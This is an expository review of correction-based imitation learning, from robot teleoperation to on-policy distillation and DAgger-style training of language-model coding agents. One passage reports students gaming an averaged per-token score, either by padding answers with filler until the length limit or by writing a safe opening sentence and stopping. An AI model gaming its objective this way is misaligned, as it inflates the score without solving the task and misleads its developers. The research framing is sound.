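People notice many mistakes only after they have begun to cause trouble. If an operator intervenes two seconds late and the robot makes 30 decisions per second, the recording contains 60 actions that lead toward the failure. A learner that trains on the whole rollout copies all of them. Zhu and colleagues' rewinding lets the operator try again to intervene at the right moment, but it doesn't change the earlier recording. Li and colleagues' progress scores reduce the influence of the bad actions after they have been recorded. When a robot had to insert a part into a socket, the stretches just before interventions received on average 42 percent of the weight of normal ones.

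Even a timely correction can be hard to learn from if it doesn't fit the policy's other behavior. Xu and colleagues had operators collect one round of data without seeing the policy's predicted movements or the marked trouble spots. The success rate fell from 80 to 40 percent for folding clothes and from 40 to 15 percent for stacking cubes. When operators had this guidance, the rates instead rose to 90 and 55 percent. The researchers think the unguided operators solved problems in ways too different from what the policy already did, so learning the new movements disrupted the old ones. The test removed both kinds of guidance at once, so it can't show which one prevented the damage.

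Differences between people cause a similar problem. Allshire and colleagues studied this with demonstrations of T-shirt folding. One operator took 59 seconds on average and folded neatly, while another took 205 seconds and folded less well. A policy trained on everyone's demonstrations without operator labels finished 4 of 10 trials. Training only on the more skilled operator's 19.5 hours of demonstrations did no better, with 2 of 10. The researchers then trained a policy on everyone's data with an operator label on each example. This policy finished 8 of 10 trials when given the skilled operator's label, and 5 of 10, with worse folds, when given the slower operator's label.

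The samples are small, but they suggest that keeping varied data and labeling its source can work better than discarding most of it. Corrections could be kept and labeled in the same way, although a person's style may differ between a hurried rescue of the robot and a planned demonstration.

Touch is another difficulty. A takeover lets the person see how the robot responds, but an operator who controls it from a distance may not feel a flap bend or a plug meet its socket. With a handheld gripper, the person feels the contact, but the recording may not include the force. SteerUMI's grippers have pressure sensors in the fingertips that can record some of what the person feels, but the recording still doesn't include the command that would make a robot apply the same force.

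Correcting robots is also tiring, and the studies contain more information about how long corrections take than about how their quality changes over a working day. Allshire and colleagues report that long sessions with a virtual-reality headset can cause motion sickness, which they reduced by letting operators see the real room behind the simulated robot. Rewinding and matching poses also give people more to do during each correction, so a procedure that produces cleaner recordings in a short experiment may be harder to keep up for hours.

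Practice can make corrections look more useful than they are, because operators record them after the first demonstrations and may be better at the task by then. For the T-shirt tests, Allshire and colleagues used only the later half of each operator's demonstrations because people tend to become more skilled as they go on. A fair comparison would have the same operators record additional demonstrations during the same period as the corrections, alternating between the two so that practice and fatigue affect both equally.

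## Corrections from a stronger model for language models

Corrections for robots are expensive because a person usually has to supply them. When the learner is a language model (the *student*), the expert is usually a more capable language model (the *teacher*), which can correct the student in as many states as the compute budget allows.

For a language model, the state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus whatever the student has already written. Some language models work as *agents* that use tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent's state also includes its earlier commands and their results, and one action is usually a whole *turn*, which consists of some reasoning followed by a tool call. The language-model form of passive imitation is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the teacher writes solutions and the student trains on them with log loss. This is behavior cloning,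 and it has the usual weakness that the student has no example of how to continue after its own wrong step.

Answers are much easier to get from a teacher model, though, because a language model can compute its next-token probabilities at every position of a finished text in a single pass. If the student writes 2,000 tokens, one pass of the teacher yields 2,000 expert answers, each giving a probability for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single action. An engineer who can get an answer in every state hardly needs a gate. It's also easy to return to an earlier prefix by copying the text, whereas moving a robot's fingers back to an earlier position doesn't restore the marker they dropped. The main uncertainty is how good the teacher's answers are in states that only the student would reach.

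### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* trains the student on its own text, with the teacher's token probabilities as the target. A common version repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a response, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens after the same prefix.
3. For every token, a program calculates Δ = log(π_T(token | prefix) / π_S(token | prefix)), where π_T is the teacher and π_S the student.
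4. Training makes tokens with a positive Δ more likely and tokens with a negative Δ less likely.

Suppose that at some point in a calculation the student writes "plus" with probability 0.6 and "minus" with probability 0.4, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Then Δ is −1.79 for "plus" and 0.81 for "minus". Its average over the student's own choices is −0.75, which is minus the *reverse KL divergence*

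KL(π_S‖π_T) = the sum over all tokens a of π_S(a) · log(π_S(a)/π_T(a)).

This divergence is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text instead minimizes the *forward* divergence, KL(π_T‖π_S). The choice matters if the student can't copy the teacher exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose probabilities have two separate peaks and a student limited to a single bell curve. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and puts much of its probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Minimizing reverse KL fits the student to one peak and leaves out the other.

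As in DAgger, the student in on-policy distillation chooses the states, but the teacher's feedback can be less informative. In DAgger, the expert names the right action, while Δ only scores the token the student wrote. Song and Zheng explain that when training lowers a bad token's score, it raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. If the student gives another wrong token a probability of 10 percent and the right one 0.01 percent, the wrong one's score rises 1,000 times as much. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token avoids this problem but takes more computing resources.

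The method has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have described using it or a closely related one. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* replicates a Qwen3 result in which the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Reinforcement learning typically gives the student one score for a whole attempt, whereas the teacher scores every token.

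In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that distillation clearly raised the chance that a small student would solve a math problem when given up to 64 attempts. With up to 1,024 attempts, the student without distillation nearly caught up. They concluded that the teacher mostly helps the student find solutions it could already reach, rather than giving it new abilities. They also found that, with the same total computation, the student learned more from one response to each of many problems than from eight responses to each of fewer problems.

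### A teacher that takes over midway

Distribution shift should be worse for agents than for models that write a single answer, because an agent's mistakes also change the files and command results it sees later. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this shift in agents that fix software bugs. The student models had already trained on recordings of the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran students and teacher 50 times each on ten tasks, converted each history into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the student and teacher distributions turn by turn. The distance between them dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

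Their remedy, *on-policy expert corrections*, is a takeover at a random moment:

1. The student starts work on a bug.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the teacher takes over and works until the end. Nobody tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The finished patch has to pass the project's tests, or the researchers discard the attempt.
4. They also discard attempts that repeat the same action three times in a row or issue 20 file-reading commands in a row.
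5. The student trains on the teacher's turns only. Its own turns remain visible as context.

In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher took over, found it, fixed it and tested the fix. DAgger would have asked the teacher for an action at each of those 29 turns but carried out none of the teacher's actions, so nobody could have checked whether they led to a working patch. However, DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't apply when the teacher finishes the attempt, because the states after the handover result from the teacher's actions rather than the student's.

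Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and similar requests from real software projects. Their student with 32 billion parameters (32B) gave these results:

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full teacher attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full teacher attempts | 40.0% |

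The second and fourth rows use almost the same number of attempts, but the student solved 20 more tasks when takeovers replaced about a third of the full attempts. Takeovers worked best when combined with full attempts. Late takeovers may also teach slightly more than early ones. In a smaller test, the student solved 31.0 percent of tasks when the teacher had taken over in the first six turns and 32.6 percent when it had taken over after turn 15, a difference of eight tasks.

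Training on the student's own turns as well removed nearly all the benefit, leaving the 32B student at 31.8 percent. Keeping the repetitive attempts instead lowered its score to 36.4 percent, although they made up less than 4 percent of the data and had all passed the tests. Training on its own turns didn't hurt a 7B student, but including the repetitive attempts made it perform worse than before the corrections.

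### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, the teacher supplies an action, and a weighted random choice determines whether that action or the student's is executed. The student then trains on the teacher's actions with ordinary log loss. This needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities.

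The researchers ran five rounds of 512 attempts each. The teacher's share of the turns, β, was 100 percent in the first round, 80 percent in the second and 60 percent after that. They trained on each round's new data instead of adding it to the old, so the procedure is DAgger-style without the aggregation. The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. On the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran on the researchers' system, the students solved the following shares:

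| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher takes over midway | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These small models are far behind the best coding agents of 2026, so their scores are useful for comparing training methods but don't measure what agents can do. Turn-by-turn mixing scored highest at both sizes, beating on-policy distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger. If the scores were independent, chance alone would fairly often produce differences of about three percentage points. Neither lead is therefore conclusive by itself, but two leads of similar size make chance a less likely explanation.

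The students improved partly by learning to submit a patch at all. Before training, the 4B student submitted patches for 52 percent of tasks, and about 21 percent of those patches worked. After fine-tuning or on-policy distillation, it submitted patches for about 98 percent of tasks, and about 24 percent worked. With turn-by-turn mixing, it submitted patches just as often, but 28 percent worked. The untrained student may have submitted patches mainly for easier tasks, which would hide some of the improvement from the other methods. Even so, mixing seems to have improved the patches themselves, not just how often the student submitted one.

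Li and colleagues also had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks alone and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's, using the reverse KL divergence averaged over the student's text. With fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with more training. With turn-by-turn mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Further fine-tuning on the teacher's attempts thus made the student less like the teacher in the states the student reached by itself, as one would expect from distribution shift. On-policy distillation trains directly on this divergence, but early in training its divergence was still near 0.126 when that of mixing had already reached 0.10. The researchers attribute the delay to the student being weak at the start, when it rarely gets far enough into a task alone for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

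The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite even, because turn-by-turn mixing may have had more training data. For fine-tuning, the teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks, but the researchers kept only the 684 attempts that passed the tests. Mixing involved a similar amount of teacher work, 2,560 attempts, and the researchers kept every attempt that ended in a valid submission, right or wrong. In a separate test of the 4B student with matched amounts of training data, mixing still did better. It reached 26 percent on a subset of 100 tasks, while fine-tuning peaked at 20 percent and then slipped to 19.

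The states didn't come from the student alone, either. DAgger's guarantee requires β to approach zero on average, but here it never fell below 60 percent. At that level, the chance that the student takes any given five turns in a row is about 1 percent, so the training data consist mostly of isolated student errors that the teacher could soon repair. That may limit how well the student handles a long series of its own mistakes, but it may also explain why the teacher's answers were so useful.

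### Training only on problems the student fails

If corrections help most where the learner goes wrong, it seems sensible to concentrate on the problems it fails. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with competition mathematics. From 8,000 problems, they selected those that a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved no more than 75 percent of the time, then trained on 904 of them using on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. They tried five ways of changing the student. Full fine-tuning adjusted all its weights, a trained rewriter rephrased the problems, and the other three added small learned signals to an otherwise frozen model.

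None of the main configurations improved the student's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and most lowered it. The student's probabilities still moved closer to the teacher's throughout training. Similarly, the cloned driving policies had a lower error on recorded data but drove worse.

The researchers count eight configurations, all of which scored lower after training. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of eight results in the same direction would be 0.0078. That figure overstates the evidence. The five main configurations share the same 30 test problems, so their results aren't independent. Two of the other three didn't test on-policy distillation, because one had no teacher and the other trained directly on written solutions.

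The results were also noisy. One configuration lost 6.7, 20.0 and 0.0 percentage points in three runs that differed only in their random seed, and the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0 to 46.7 percent. When Yang and colleagues tested two of the trained students on the 2025 competition, each solved one more problem than before training. They therefore claim that the direction of the effect is consistent, but do not claim a particular size of loss.

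As a positive control, they used the same training program to distill a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher into a student a third its size, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose from 43.6 to 48.2 percent, a gain that chance would rarely produce. The program therefore works, but because this control changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty at once, it can't show that concentrating on failed problems caused the losses.

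Yang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having to give feedback on a solution that has already gone wrong. Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and then uses 54 for the rest of a 1,000-token solution. At the wrong digit, the prefix is still correct, so the teacher gives 56 a high probability and the feedback is good. After that, a teacher that treats the text as correct gives 54 a high probability in every later step, so hundreds of tokens train the student to continue from the wrong product and only one trains it to multiply correctly.

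### When the teacher continues the error

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. The researchers took 85 wrong student answers to problems that the teacher usually solves from scratch, cut each answer at several points, and had the teacher continue from there. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct results fell from 82 to 29 percent, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1 to 35 percent.

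The teacher could still recognize errors. When the researchers prompted it to point out mistakes in the same text, about the same proportion of its objections were valid at every length, though they didn't measure how many mistakes it missed. Continuing a text and criticizing it are different tasks, so a teacher can continue from a step that it would identify as wrong if prompted to check it. On-policy distillation uses only the teacher's probabilities for continuing the text.

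Repetition causes a similar problem. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) examines teachers that take over from a student stuck in a loop, and explains how the loop can reinforce itself during distillation. If the teacher assigns high probability to the next repetition, the student is rewarded for writing it. Lauffer and colleagues' filter removes such attempts, but ordinary on-policy distillation has no comparable filter.

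The student's states can also get harder as training goes on. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the original student finished text begun by later versions of itself, so any change in its success rate must come from the text it was given. It already did worse when continuing from points deep in responses by the version trained for 50 steps. With more training, the decline spread to earlier points.

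A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. Wang and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with four different teachers. The most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with additional reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2 percent on the 2025 competition. To find out why, they averaged Δ over each response. With this teacher, the student's wrong responses had a higher average than its correct ones, so the feedback favored wrong answers. The best student came from a teacher of its own size, also with additional reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must also be able to do something the student hasn't yet learned.

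Averaging Δ over a response creates another way to improve the score without solving the problem. Suppose a wrong solution of 500 tokens has a total Δ of −100, or −0.2 per token. If the student adds 1,500 tokens of filler with a Δ of 0, the average rises to −0.05. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues saw responses grow until they hit the length limit. In another, the student learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. Limiting extreme values of Δ prevented both problems.

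### An objective that prefers the wrong beginning

Even a teacher with good judgment in every state can lead to a bad target. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a student that learns from several teachers at once. Their analysis also covers the common setup with one teacher and a penalty that keeps the student close to its original policy, because that policy then acts as a second teacher.

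If the student minimizes its average reverse KL divergence from two teachers p₁ and p₂, with weights w and 1 − w, its ideal probability for a complete response y is proportional to

p₁(y)^w · p₂(y)^(1−w).

Forward KL instead leads to the ordinary weighted average w·p₁(y) + (1 − w)·p₂(y).

In one example, every response is a string of the letters *a* and *b*, and the correct first letter is *a*. The expert teacher, which has a weight of 0.9, chooses *a* with 99 percent probability for the first letter and after any *a*. After a *b*, it chooses each letter half the time. The second teacher always chooses at random.

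Since the random teacher gives every complete response the same probability, only p₁(y)^0.9 matters. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.9 keeps the responses in the same order but increases the relative weight of the less likely ones. For example, it turns a ratio of 1,000 to 1 into about 500 to 1. The expert's probability after an a is concentrated in a few responses, while after a b it is spread evenly over a huge number of unlikely ones. Each of these gains a little, and together they can outweigh the good responses. The formula gives the following probabilities of starting correctly:

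| Length of response | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| 40 letters | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| 100 letters | 11.4% | 94.1% |

When responses are 68 letters or longer, the target gives the wrong first letter a higher probability than the right one, even though the single most likely response is still all a's. Di and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen however small the random teacher's weight is, if the responses are long enough.

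The theorem describes an ideal target and doesn't show that this effect causes failures in practice. With one teacher and no penalty, the ideal student is a copy of the teacher, so the effect disappears. The effect also depends on an objective that covers whole responses. Many implementations treat each prefix as fixed and adjust only the next token, so in this example their target would be 98.4 percent at any length. Yang and colleagues' results therefore need a different explanation, such as a teacher that continues the student's errors.

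### Whether the teacher can recover

A correction helps only if the expert can recover from the state it is shown. In the earlier cliff example, recovery was physically impossible. In text, it is nearly always possible, because a model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. But if the teacher doesn't do this, the error does as much harm as one that nobody could repair, and even a perfect copy of the teacher would fail from there.

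An engineer can measure the room for improvement by having the teacher and the student each finish the same partial response written by the student. The difference between their success rates is what the student would gain, on average, by copying the teacher perfectly from that point on. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), one teacher's success rate was 48.5 percentage points higher than its student's at the start of a problem, but only 9.9 points higher after 90 percent of the student's response.

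This may help reconcile the results on software with those on mathematics. In turn-by-turn mixing, the teacher seldom takes over after a long series of errors, and when it does, failed tests or error messages can reveal them. In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the final tests remove attempts where the teacher didn't recover from the errors. Yang and colleagues' teacher had neither safeguard. It commented on whole solutions to problems the student often got wrong, without acting itself or seeing any outside evidence of a mistake. No experiment has yet changed only these conditions, so the explanation remains tentative.

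One solution is to train on less of the student's text. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, stop each response after a fixed number of tokens, before the teacher's feedback deteriorates, and report better results than with full responses. But in the mathematics experiments of *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), students trained on only the first 100 tokens stopped improving early and finished 6.6 points behind students trained on full responses. Their training had never covered how to end an answer, and eventually 57 percent of their responses reached the length limit. As a compromise, *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains the student on the whole response if its answer was right and only on an early part if it was wrong.

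The teacher can also learn to recover. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, gave a teacher unfinished solutions by the student and rewarded it for reaching the right answer without changing what the student had written. They compared it with the original teacher and with one that had practiced on whole problems. Each then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student by ordinary on-policy distillation. The average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were:

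| Teacher's extra practice | Teacher from the start | Teacher from the student's text | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% |
| Whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% |
| The student's unfinished solutions | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% |

Practicing on whole problems made the teacher better at solving them but hardly better at completing the student's attempts correctly, and its student did no better than the original teacher's. Practicing on unfinished solutions produced a teacher that was slightly weaker at solving problems but had the best student. The differences between students are small, but their ranking matches the teachers' ability to continue from the student's text more closely than their ability to solve problems alone. When Ma and colleagues also let the teacher take over for short stretches, the student's score rose to 47.65 percent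 with the teacher that had practiced on unfinished solutions and 45.35 percent with the one that had practiced on whole problems.
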